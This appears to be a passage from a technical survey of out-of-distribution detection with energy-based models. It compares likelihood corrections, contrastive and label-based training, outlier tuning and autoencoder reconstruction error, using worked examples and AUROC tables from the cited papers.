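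WAIC, the mean log-likelihood of several models minus the variance, is meant to be lower for unfamiliar inputs because the models should disagree more about them. Choi and colleagues themselves wrote that it shouldn't work, because for models fitted to a normal distribution, WAIC is highest at the centre, like the likelihood. Morningstar and colleagues could not reproduce the high AUROC on house numbers. Nor could Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained five Glow models in 2019 and found that the WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10. Changing the optimiser and stopping training early, as Choi and colleagues had done, did not help.

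Zhang and colleagues describe a simple version of Morningstar and colleagues' density-of-states method that uses the likelihood as its only statistic. It estimates how often each likelihood value occurs in training and flags inputs with rare values. Zhang and colleagues see both this method and the typicality test as ways to correct for model error, so the success of these methods is not evidence that the true density of house numbers is high.

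The corrections differ in whether they can do without Z:

| Correction | Effect of dropping Z |
|---|---|
| Typicality test | None, if the average comes from the same model |
| Likelihood ratio | None on the ranking, but the two energies need comparable scales |
| Input complexity | None on the ranking, but the energy must be in units of code length |
| WAIC | Can change the ranking |
| Density of states | None, if the statistics are energies of one model |

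Scale is an obstacle for average-energy training. Multiplying every energy by ten doesn't change the ranking by itself, but it can once another quantity is subtracted. Likelihood training can learn the right scale, whereas the average-energy loss always falls as the scale shrinks. For WAIC, the variance of E_θ(x) + log Z_θ over models θ includes twice the covariance between the two terms, which depends on x.

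None of these corrections can work against every kind of unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a score based on the exact density is no better than chance at detecting some kinds. For instance, if the familiar data follow a standard normal distribution in the plane, you can move every point to the diagonal without changing its distance from the origin. Each point then keeps its density under the original distribution, even though the new data all lie on a single line.

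### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) scored inputs by the logarithm of the squared length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the weights of a layer in a Glow model. This score tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. Partly trained models mostly matched or beat fully trained ones, so a better density model was not necessarily a better detector.

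Zhang and colleagues had already found a case where a trained model's likelihood was a better out-of-distribution score than the true density. They treated one trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second on 40,000 samples from it. On CelebA faces, the second model had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first.

The gradient score can depend on Z even though there is only one model. The gradient of log Z is the same for every input, but adding the same vector to different gradients can change which is longest. For example, with a single weight, adding 3 to gradients of 1 and −2 gives 4 and 1, so the first gradient is now the longer one instead of the second.

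In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that likelihood still fails as an out-of-distribution score. Their likelihood baseline had an AUROC of 0.046 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. Its AUROC of 0.954 with the roles reversed reflects the same failure, because the baseline was still trained on CIFAR-10 and swapping the datasets turns 0.046 into 1 − 0.046 = 0.954. A density-of-states baseline did no better in the first comparison, with an AUROC of 0.040. This is surprising because the method should flag unusually high likelihoods. The result might reflect how they implemented it.

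Their own method adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and asks a diffusion model to predict the noise. It records the total squared size of the predictions and how much they change between noise levels. It then compares these two numbers with those of about 100 familiar images, using the score

s(x) = −T log Σ exp(−dᵢ/T),

where dᵢ is the distance to familiar image i. This is a free energy whose hidden variable picks one of the familiar images. The AUROC on house numbers was 0.951, perhaps partly because distance can flag unusually low values as well as high ones. Against CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in other classes, it was only 0.547.

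### What normalisation changes during training

The plane data from the PCA example allow an exact comparison. The wide coordinate x₁ has variance 4 and the narrow coordinate x₂ has variance 0.25. PCA with k = 1, which only lowers average energy, has minimum energy x₂². A normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood has, up to a constant, the energy

E(x) = ½(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25).

The table gives AUROCs for normally distributed data.

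| Unfamiliar data | PCA minimum energy | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 2 in the narrow direction | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| The two variances exchanged | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Shifted by 2 in the wide direction | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Shifted by 100 in the wide direction | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Narrow variance reduced to 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Which score is better depends on the direction in which the unfamiliar data differ. The likelihood model has to learn the width of the wide direction, because the log Z term penalises a density that is too wide, so it can detect large shifts there that PCA misses completely. PCA does slightly better when the data differ in the narrow direction, because ordinary variation in the wide direction adds noise to the likelihood. Neither score detects the simpler data in the last row.

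Results on images are harder to interpret. For models trained on clothing and tested on digits, the estimated likelihood from Choi and colleagues' variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.423. Tonin and colleagues' projection error did far better, but so did the reconstruction error of their own variational autoencoder, a type of model normally trained on a likelihood bound. The choice of score may therefore matter more than leaving log Z out of training. A fair test would train the same network with and without normalisation and score the same images with both versions.

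### Minimum energy and curvature

A model with a hidden variable can also lose information by taking the minimum instead of the free energy. If z is continuous and T = 1, the free energy is

F(x) = −log ∫ exp(−E(x, z)) dz.

The Laplace approximation estimates this integral from the shape of the energy around its minimum. Let z\* be the best hidden value for x, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of E with respect to z at that point. The first derivatives are zero at the minimum, so nearby

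E(x, z) ≈ M(x) + ½(z − z\*)ᵀH(z − z\*).

Substituting this leaves a Gaussian integral, which equals exp(−M(x)) / √det(H/2π). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F(x) ≈ M(x) + ½ log det(H/2π).

The second term is small when the minimum is broad, meaning that many hidden values fit almost equally well, and large when the minimum is narrow. The approximation requires that one minimum dominate and that the energy be close to quadratic around it. At temperature T, the second term becomes (T/2) log det(H/2πT).

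For PCA, H is twice the identity matrix for every input, so the extra term is constant and the two scores rank inputs the same way. On the ellipse from the first section, however, the points (2, 0) and (0, 1) both have minimum energy 0 but have curvatures of 2 and 8. At low temperatures, the free energy is therefore higher at (0, 1) by about (T/2) log 4 ≈ 0.69T. As the angle changes, the point on the ellipse moves more slowly near (2, 0), so more angles give points close to (2, 0). If the training angles were evenly spread, the data would be denser there too.

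The centre (0, 0) and the point (3, 0) both have minimum energy 1 and curvature 6. But two points of the ellipse tie for closest to the centre, while only one is closest to (3, 0). The second minimum lowers the free energy of the centre by about T log 2, which the approximation misses if it uses only one minimum.

Ignoring curvature makes the score less useful when a model can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs, but only with a narrow range of codes. Suppose the training data form two clusters, and the decoder's output crosses the gap between them quickly as z changes. An input in the gap can have almost zero minimum energy. If the output changes 100 times as fast there as in the clusters, and the reconstruction error determines the curvature H, then H is 10,000 times as large. This raises the extra term by ½ log 10,000 ≈ 4.6, which could help identify the input as unusual.

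Ignoring curvature helps when unfamiliar inputs have broad minima. For example, a blank image might leave many parts of the code almost undetermined. If the curvature were ten times smaller in each of 50 independent code directions, the extra term would be about 58 lower, which could make the blank image look very familiar under the free energy. The minimum energy avoids this bias towards simple images. It also avoids computing H, which is unreliable if the search for z\* stops early.

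### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that a density would be an unreliable score even if the model were perfect, because it depends on how one writes down the data. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of the transformed data is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where |det J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. Stretching a region lowers its density, although the data in it are the same.

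Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. For example, suppose a camera stores a brightness x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The value 0.9 has density 1.8 and the value 0.1 has density 0.2. If the camera had stored x² instead, the density would be 1 everywhere, and no value would look unusual. If it had stored x³, the density would be 2/(3x), which is 0.74 for the first value and 6.67 for the second, so the ranking would be reversed. The typicality test also uses densities, so its results depend on the choice of coordinates too.

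In their example, almost all pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would probably pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the shades of black fill 1,000 times as much colour space as white does, so black and white have the same density, and a perfect density model flags only the dark grey.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates can't move an input with zero density into the region where the data lie, so a perfect density still separates familiar from unfamiliar data if the two don't overlap. Likelihood ratios don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels, but they require a guess about the unfamiliar data.

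Part of the argument does not apply to an energy score. An energy is a number assigned to an input, so a trained model can keep the same energy when the input is written differently, with no stretching factor. Relabelling the hidden values also leaves the minimum over z unchanged, though it may change the free energy. On the ellipse, using distance along the curve instead of the angle as the hidden variable makes the curvature 2 at every point, which removes the difference between (2, 0) and (0, 1).

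When both models are retrained in rescaled coordinates, the unnormalised model can depend more on the choice of coordinates than the likelihood does. In the plane example, dividing the wide coordinate by 8 reduces its variance from 4 to 0.0625, below the 0.25 of the other coordinate. PCA with k = 1 now keeps x₂ and scores x₁, so its AUROC for the shift of 2 in x₂ falls from 0.995 to 0.5. A normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood ranks every input as before, because the rescaling changes volume by the same factor everywhere. More data would not help PCA, because the squared error itself determines which differences count as large. A deep network could learn features that undo the rescaling, but a reconstruction error measured in pixels would still depend on how the camera stores brightness.

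## What is gained by also raising the energy of other inputs or labels?

Contrastive training raises the energy of inputs or labels other than the data, which gives a direct reason to expect high energy on unfamiliar inputs. How much this helps depends on which inputs or labels are used. Raising the energy of the model's own samples prevents collapse but improves detection unevenly. Raising the energy of wrong labels affects unfamiliar inputs only indirectly. Detection improves most when researchers choose photographs to serve as outliers in training, at least if the test inputs resemble those photographs.

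### Samples from the model

As the first section noted, the log Z term in the likelihood loss makes training raise the energy of the model's own samples. Differentiating log Z with respect to the model's parameters shows why:

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ −∇E(x) exp(−E(x)) dx.

Since exp(−E(x))/Z is the model's density, the right-hand side is minus the average of ∇E over samples from the model. Hence

∇L_lik = mean of ∇E over the data − mean of ∇E over samples from the model.

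If the samples have the same distribution as the data, the two terms cancel and training stops.

The widening curve from the first section has energy x²/(2s²), whose derivative with respect to the width s is −x²/s³. Suppose the data have variance 1 and s is currently 2. The data term is then −1/8, so average-energy training would widen the curve further. The model's samples have variance 4, so their term is −4/8. The full gradient subtracts this term from the data term, giving −1/8 + 4/8 = 3/8, and a step against it narrows the curve. At s = 1 the two terms are equal, so the gradient is zero.

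Samples from the model make better counterexamples than random noise because they concentrate wherever the energy is low, including places where it shouldn't be. But exact sampling takes too long. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2002, starts Markov chains at training inputs and runs them for only a few steps. Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, write its objective as

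KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) − KL(q ‖ p_θ),

where q is the distribution of the inputs after those few steps. The steps can only bring the inputs closer to the model's distribution, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero when the model matches the data.

Short chains that start at the data can miss a distant mistake. Suppose the data lie near −1 and the energy has an accidental second valley near +1. Chains that start near −1 rarely cross the ridge, so training leaves the second valley alone. Du and Mordatch instead start 5% of their chains from random noise and the rest from a buffer of earlier samples. Each step moves the image downhill and adds a little noise:

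x ← x − (λ/2)∇ₓE(x) + noise with variance λ.

Even with perfect sampling, contrastive training can't give two inputs different energies if the architecture always gives them the same energy. The small Hopfield network from earlier gave both the stored pattern (1, 1, 1) and its opposite (−1, −1, −1) an energy of −6. A Hopfield energy depends only on products of pairs of units, and these products are the same for both patterns, so no choice of weights can give them different energies. Nearly all samples from this model are one of these two patterns, so the sample term almost exactly cancels the data term.

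### From 0.63 to 0.91, and back to 0.78

Du and Mordatch trained such a model on CIFAR-10 without labels. Its AUROC on SVHN house numbers was 0.63, about twice that of the better likelihood model in the same test but still poor for a detector. The AUROC was 0.48 on photographs of textures and 0.30 on images of a single colour, so the single-colour images usually still had lower energy than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

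Du and Mordatch give two explanations for the improvement. The first is that sampling removes spurious minima. The second is that an unrestricted network can represent separate clusters of data more easily than a flow, which has to deform one connected distribution to fit them. Their comparison changed both the training and the architecture, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. The failure on single-colour images may occur because the sampler rarely visits them. These images fill a tiny part of the input space, so even a very low energy there gives them little total probability.

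Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, added labels. For an image x, an ordinary classifier computes a number f_y(x), called a logit, for each label y and converts the logits into class probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits can carry other information. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, treats −f_y(x) as the energy of the image with label y. They train it with the usual label loss plus the sample term above, which is applied to the free energy.

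On house numbers, JEM's free energy had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the same network's highest class probability and 0.93 for an ordinary classifier's. On CelebA faces, JEM's free energy had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary classifier's highest probability. The extra training therefore helped with some unfamiliar images, but it didn't make the energy the best score for house numbers.

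Du and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to a missing term in the gradient. Changing the weights changes both the energy of the samples and where the sampler ends up, but contrastive divergence usually ignores the second effect. Training can then produce an energy surface that is hard to sample from instead of one that fits the data. Their added loss adjusts the weights so that the last sampling step reaches lower energy, and it favours samples that lie far from their nearest neighbours among 100 earlier ones. They also scored each image at three resolutions, and they flipped, recoloured, rescaled and blurred the samples so that the chains could jump between images.

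The AUROC on house numbers rose to 0.91. Du and colleagues suggest that their sampler explores more of the energy surface and so leaves fewer spurious minima. They tested how each change separately affected image quality and stability, but those tests do not show which change improved detection.

*Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) lists the original AUROCs next to lower ones that Yoon and colleagues later reported for the same method, in 2023. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with energy as the score. The last column uses blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images.

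| Model | House numbers | Textures | CIFAR-100 | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Mordatch, 2019 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| JEM, with labels, 2019 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| The same method, measured in 2023 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.53 | not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The drop on CIFAR-100, from 0.83 to 0.53, matters most because CIFAR-100 photographs differ from CIFAR-10 photographs mainly in what they show. At 0.53, the energy barely separates the two datasets.

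### Counterexamples made from noise

Zhu and colleagues make sampling easier by adding noise to the data at six levels. At each level, the model recovers an image from a noisier version of it. The energy includes an extra term, the squared distance to the noisier image, which keeps the sampler close to that image. A second network proposes a starting point, and 15 Langevin steps refine it. Training lowers the energy of the true image and raises the energy of the refined proposal.

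This produced much better images than the earlier models, with a Fréchet inception distance of 4.31 compared with 25.1 for Du and colleagues' model. Detection did not improve correspondingly, as the house-number and texture columns show. An earlier method of the same kind, without the second network, had a distance of 9.58 but an AUROC of only 0.44 on CIFAR-100. Realistic samples show that the model has few large low-energy regions in the wrong places, but they provide little evidence about inputs that the sampler almost never reaches.

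Equilibrium Matching, which Wang and Du introduced in 2025, avoids sampling during training. It blends training images with random noise and trains a network to predict a gradient that points from the image towards the noise and shrinks to zero at the image itself. If this is the gradient of an energy function, the energy rises along the path from each image to noise. Images of house numbers do not lie on these paths, so their energy depends on how the network generalises from the blends. The denoising network described earlier gave house numbers lower energy than its own training images, which shows that such generalisation can fail.

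### The same network under different training

Results from separate papers reflect differences in architecture as well as training. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by training the same small image network in several ways. One version used contrastive divergence, and another used VERA, in which a generator network supplies the samples. A third used sliced score matching, which uses no counterexamples and only shapes the slope and curvature of the energy at the training data. Sliced score matching is therefore more similar to average-energy training than the other two methods are, though its curvature term rules out a flat surface.

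The paper compares these energies with the likelihood of a normalising flow and the free energy of an ordinary classifier, using average precision rather than AUROC. Average precision ranks the inputs from most to least familiar, finds the share of truly familiar inputs down to each familiar one, and averages those shares. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a random score gets about 50 out of 100 and a perfectly reversed one gets 100(1 − log 2) ≈ 30.7. The lowest values in the paper are 30.69, so at least some of the test sets were evidently balanced.

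The table gives average precision. The models in the first three result columns were trained on CIFAR-10, and those in the last two on Fashion-MNIST clothing.

| Score | House numbers | CelebA faces | CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits | Printed letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | 60.7 | 43.9 | 50.5 | 31.7 | 76.9 |
| Sliced score matching | 45.8 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 | 57.3 |
| VERA | 37.3 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
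| Normalising flow | 31.6 | 74.7 | 58.3 | 49.0 | 93.7 |
| Classifier's free energy | 47.5 | 64.5 | 62.8 | 82.5 | 50.9 |

No method was consistently best. Contrastive divergence was best on house numbers, but its standard deviation across runs was 24.6 points, and it was the worst on digits and faces. Averaged over all tests, including two tables of non-image data, its scores were 11.9% higher than the flow's. VERA's were 4.3% higher, and sliced score matching's were 4.3% lower. Counterexamples seem to have helped somewhat on average, but the choice of unfamiliar data mattered more.

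Elflein and colleagues suspected that the energies depended on simple properties such as smoothness, so they smoothed images of random noise by averaging over larger and larger blocks. The models without labels gave the smoother images lower energy, as likelihood models do, while a model trained with labels did not. The researchers then tried three changes to the features: adding a classification loss, training the energy on features from an existing classifier instead of on pixels, and adding bottlenecks that compressed the features to a fifth of their size after each block of the network.

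The next table shows the average percentage change in average precision on real unfamiliar images. The three numbers in each cell are for contrastive divergence, sliced score matching and VERA.

| Change | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | −10.8, +7.3, −1.2 | +47.2, +50.6, +33.7 |
| Features from a classifier | +48.6, +53.8, +50.2 | +95.8, +58.4, +15.1 |
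| Bottlenecks | +20.2, +14.8, +19.7 | +68.0, +1.8, +26.8 |

A classification loss helped greatly on clothing images but not reliably on CIFAR-10. It also worsened detection of artificial inputs, such as noise and constant images, by 11.7% on average. With a heavier weight on this loss, the energy kept falling as inputs moved far from the data. Classifier features were a more dependable way to use labels. With contrastive divergence, these features raised the score on house numbers from 60.7 to 97.4.

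The bottleneck result is directly relevant to average-energy training, which often relies on a bottleneck to prevent collapse. Elflein and colleagues' models already had other protection against collapse, so a gain from bottlenecks would mean that compression also produces more useful features. The individual results are less convincing than the averages, though. For contrastive divergence on CIFAR-10, bottlenecks raised the score on house numbers from 60.7 to 78.0 but lowered it on textures from 76.2 to 63.5 and on LSUN scenes from 54.4 to 43.8.

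### Wrong labels

A classifier raises energies without sampling any images. Liu and colleagues use the same joint energy as JEM, E(x, y) = −f_y(x), but train only on the label loss. Minimising over the labels means choosing the largest logit, so the minimum energy is

M(x) = min over y of −f_y(x) = −(largest logit).

The label loss for an image x with correct label y is, at temperature 1,

−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) + log Σ exp(−E(x, j)) = E(x, y) − F(x),

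where F is the free energy and the sum runs over all labels j. Its gradient is

(1 − p_y) ∇E(x, y) − Σ p_j ∇E(x, j),

where p_j is the probability of label j and this sum runs over the wrong labels only. If the correct label has probability 0.7 and two wrong ones have 0.2 and 0.1, a training step lowers the correct label's energy with weight 0.3 and raises the others with weights 0.2 and 0.1.

The label loss pushes the energies of the wrong labels up by as much, in total, as it pushes the correct label's energy down. Adding the same amount to the energies of all labels of an image changes the free energy F(x) by that amount but doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore never directly trains the overall energy level, which the detector uses. Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the free energy of familiar images, because the correct label contributes most to it.

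This is plausible for an ordinary network but doesn't follow from the loss. Suppose a classifier with two labels always has opposite logits, u and −u. Its minimum energy is −|u|, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident. Training makes |u| large on familiar images. An unfamiliar image with few of the features that separate the classes will have a small |u| and a high energy, but one with many of those features will have a low energy, even if it is unusual in other ways.

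In this two-label example, energy and the highest class probability (the softmax score) rank images identically. With more labels, they can differ. The formula for the softmax score gives

log(highest class probability) = F(x) − M(x).

The softmax score thus depends only on the gap between the free energy and the minimum energy, because the overall energy level cancels. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number with nearly the same softmax scores, 1.0 and 0.99. The photograph's free energy is −11.19 and the house number's is −7.11, a difference of 4.08. With ten labels, the minimum energy is at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 above the free energy, so it would separate the two images too.

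On six collections of unfamiliar images, the free energy of a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average FPR95 of 33.01%, compared with 51.04% for the softmax score. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. The improvement is therefore mostly at the threshold that FPR95 uses.

### Outliers that someone chooses

Liu and colleagues' second method raises the energy of actual photographs. It continues to train the classifier for ten passes over the data with an additional loss:

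mean over familiar images of max(0, F(x) − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − F(x))².

For example, with m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a familiar image with free energy −20 is 3 above its margin and has a penalty of 3² = 9, while an outlier at −7 is 2 below its margin and has a penalty of 2² = 4. Familiar images at or below m_in and outliers at or above m_out have no penalty. This loss trains the overall energy level, which the label loss leaves undetermined.

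The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of images from the web, with any that also appear in CIFAR removed. The table gives the average FPR95 over the same six test collections. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method, uses the same outliers but trains the model to give every class equal probability on them.

| Score and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, ordinary classifier | 51.04% | 80.41% |
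| Free energy, ordinary classifier | 33.01% | 73.60% |
| Softmax score, tuned with Outlier Exposure | 8.53% | 58.10% |
| Free energy, tuned on outliers | 3.32% | 47.55% |

For CIFAR-10, tuning removed nine tenths of the remaining errors without reducing the classifier's accuracy. Both tuned scores did far better than both untuned ones, so most of the gain comes from tuning with outliers rather than from switching to energy. For CIFAR-100, the tuned detector still accepted almost half of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

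The test images were not among the outliers, but both consisted largely of ordinary photographs of objects, scenes and surfaces. A narrower choice of outliers can do harm. Take the plane data from the PCA example, with variance 0.25 in the narrow direction, and let every outlier be a training point shifted by +2 in that direction. The best score for separating these outliers from the data is the likelihood ratio from the first section. Its logarithm here is

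[x₂² − (x₂ − 2)²] / (2 × 0.25) = 8x₂ − 8,

which simply rises with x₂. Inputs shifted by −2 instead would look more familiar than the training data, with an AUROC of about 0.002 for normally distributed data. PCA with k = 1 still detects shifts in both directions, because its energy is x₂². A detector that learns its outliers perfectly can thus be worse on other inputs than one that never saw an outlier.

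### Different features with the same energy

All scores computed from logits share a weakness that Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues describe in *FEVER-OOD*. The last layer of a classifier usually multiplies a list of features h(x) by a matrix of weights W to get the logits:

f(x) = Wᵀh(x).

With 128 features and ten labels, the features can change in at least 118 independent directions without changing any logit. These directions span the null space of Wᵀ. An unfamiliar image whose features differ from a familiar image's only in these directions has the same free energy, minimum energy and softmax score. In the PCA example, moving along the wide direction likewise left the energy unchanged. Other directions change the logits only slightly, and the weakest effect is proportional to the smallest singular value of W.

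Their fix adds a linear layer that reduces the number of features before the logits, and a penalty that keeps the least singular value from becoming small. They tested it on classifiers already trained on artificial outliers. One of these, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), draws its outliers from sparsely populated regions of feature space. On CIFAR-10, reducing 128 features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered the average FPR95 from 33.66% to 28.22% and raised the AUROC from 0.922 to 0.948.

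This gain may come from VOS now creating its outliers in a smaller feature space, rather than from any change to the null space. Two consecutive linear layers amount to one, so the network still maps the original 128 features to ten logits and still ignores at least 118 directions. Reducing the features to ten, which removes the null space of the last layer, made the FPR95 worse than the baseline, at 37.61%. The penalty can also make detection worse, since adding it without the extra layer to a pretrained ImageNet-100 model raised the FPR95 from 39.33% to about 65%.

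A large change in the logits, such as swapping those of "cat" and "dog", can leave the free energy unchanged. This happens because the free energy reduces all the logits to one number, and no choice of W can prevent it.

### Label energies without cross-entropy

The predictive coding networks from earlier let us vary the signal from wrong labels. Their label energies seemed to add little to the softmax score when the networks were trained with cross-entropy, the label loss above. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether this depends on cross-entropy by replacing it with squared error. It also tested Oliviers and colleagues' bidirectional network, which likewise has only squared errors.

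For each CIFAR-10 test image, Cacioli fixed each of the ten labels in turn, ran inference and recorded the energy. The score was the gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies. The AUROC measures how well a score separates the network's correct predictions from its mistakes on familiar images, not how well it detects OOD inputs. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training | Label energies | Softmax score |
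|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| Squared error | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| Bidirectional, squared error | 0.832 | 0.824 |

Without cross-entropy, the disadvantage of the label energies shrank by about half, and in the bidirectional network they were slightly ahead. Cacioli attributes much of this to the size of the logits, which were about 15 times as large under cross-entropy. Dividing them by 15 lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789, which closed two thirds of the gap. But this explains only why the softmax score does well, and most of the change was in the label energies. Between the first two rows of the table, they improved by 0.039, while the softmax score fell by just 0.006.

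The experiment provides little evidence about bidirectional inference. Cacioli had planned to treat that comparison as valid only if the hidden activities moved at least ten times as far during inference as in the standard network, but they moved only 1.6 times as far. The generative errors also made up less than 1% of the energy. The experiment is even less relevant to OOD detection because the gap between two label energies discards their overall level, as the softmax score does, so a network's minimum energy could be useful even if its gaps are uninformative.

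### Costs of the extra signal

The methods differ in what they require during training:

| Training | What raises energy away from the data | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy | Only the limits on the model | Limits that suit the data |
| Du and Mordatch | Samples from the model | Many sampling steps per update |
| JEM | Samples and wrong labels | Sampling and labels |
| Sliced score matching | Curvature of the energy at the data | Derivatives with respect to the input |
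| Zhu and colleagues | Imperfect reconstructions of noisy images | Sampling and a second network |
| Ordinary classifier | Wrong labels for the same image | Labels |
| Outlier tuning | Chosen photographs | Labels and suitable outliers |

Sampling slows training because each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one training step of a classifier. With 20 sampling steps per update, as in JEM, training takes roughly 20 times as long. JEM still needed only about 36 hours on one GPU, while Zhu and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs for about six days. Sampling is needed only during training. The trained models score an image in a single pass, whereas an energy with a continuous hidden variable may need a search for every input.

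Instability has been harder to fix. Grathwohl and colleagues report that their runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted with a lower learning rate or more regularisation. Elflein and colleagues could not get stable training with 20 sampling steps, so they used 100. Du and colleagues' extra term made training much more stable but increased computation by about 20%. Average-energy training avoids these failures but can collapse, which is harder to notice from the loss alone because the loss keeps improving.

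Unfamiliar examples can also influence results through model selection. Elflein and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 models by how well they detected held-out images from CelebA and CIFAR-100, which were also used as test sets. So even sliced score matching, whose loss uses no counterexamples, benefited from unfamiliar examples. Chong and colleagues' Deep SVDD results have the same weakness. Someone without any unfamiliar examples should expect somewhat worse results from either kind of training than these papers report.

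## When do unfamiliar inputs receive low energy?

An unfamiliar input receives low energy when the model can fit it as well as it fits the training data. The autoencoder is the clearest case. With encoder φ and decoder ψ, its energy is the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖².

An ordinary autoencoder only lowers the average of E over the training data, which is average-energy training.

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder on MNIST digits. It also reconstructed blank black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits, which they call outlier reconstruction. It failed to reconstruct a shirt, so it had not learned to copy everything. A model can therefore avoid collapse and still have a low-energy region that is far too large.

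### Low error far from the data

Average-energy training can leave inputs far from the data with zero energy, like the point (100, 0) in the PCA example. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every fully trained linear autoencoder has zero-energy points at any distance from its data.

They also explain why a network of ReLUs can behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the data, moving further out may not switch any more units on or off, so the network acts as one linear map. If that map reproduces inputs along some direction, the error stays low far from the data. Sigmoid units limit the problem because they level off, but in a test with two clusters they left a strip of low error between the clusters.

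Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points from across the code plane and measured the reconstruction error of the resulting images. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. With a model trained on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

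These low-error regions depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one epoch (one pass over the data) and came back after the next. The experiment shows that the regions exist, but it does not measure how often naturally occurring inputs fall into them. Inputs can also be optimised to have low energy.

### Blank and simple images

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so PCA fitted to photographs keeps smooth variations and leaves out fine detail. A photograph's energy is its reconstruction error, which comes mostly from this missing detail. A plain grey image has no fine detail, so its energy is close to zero. A deep autoencoder with a small code probably behaves similarly.

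Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, had an AUROC of 0.006 on images of a single shade of grey, meaning that nearly every grey image had lower energy than nearly every photograph. The AUROC was 0.175 on SVHN house numbers, so the autoencoder fails on simple images much as likelihood models do. On random noise, which no small code can describe, the AUROC was 1.0.

However, simple inputs do not always receive low energy. The autoencoder trained on digits had an AUROC of 0.934 on plain grey images. It rebuilt black ones easily because digits have black backgrounds, but its decoder had probably never learned to fill a whole image with mid-grey.

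### Low contrast

Reconstruction error also depends on the size of the input. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts from the fact that a ReLU autoencoder is linear, apart from a constant, as long as the same units stay active. Its output is then Γx + b for some matrix Γ and vector b, and

‖x − (Γx + b)‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖,

where ‖I − Γ‖ is the most that the matrix I − Γ can stretch a vector. An input close to zero therefore has an error of at most about ‖b‖. In a network without biases, b is zero, and the network rebuilds an all-zero image perfectly. The bound does not mean that large inputs have large errors, only that small ones can't.

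Zhou tested this with an autoencoder that reconstructed classifier features instead of pixels. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 labels, and the autoencoder's training included an extra term that acted on its codes. Unfamiliar images tended to produce shorter feature vectors, and the plain reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.367 on crops from TinyImageNet and 0.075 on crops from LSUN, two other photograph collections. Dividing the error by the length of the feature vector raised these to 0.986 and 0.981.

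Low-contrast photographs should cause a similar problem, though Zhou did not test them. Let g be a plain grey image that the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly, and fade a photograph x towards it:

x_a = g + a(x − g), with a between 0 and 1.

If the same units stay active, the difference between x_a and its reconstruction is a times the difference for x, so

E(x_a) = a²E(x).

Halving an image's contrast divides its energy by four. With a threshold of 3, the detector would flag an unfamiliar photograph with energy 8 but accept it at half contrast, where its energy is 2. Fog lowers contrast, so the detector might also accept an unfamiliar object photographed in fog.

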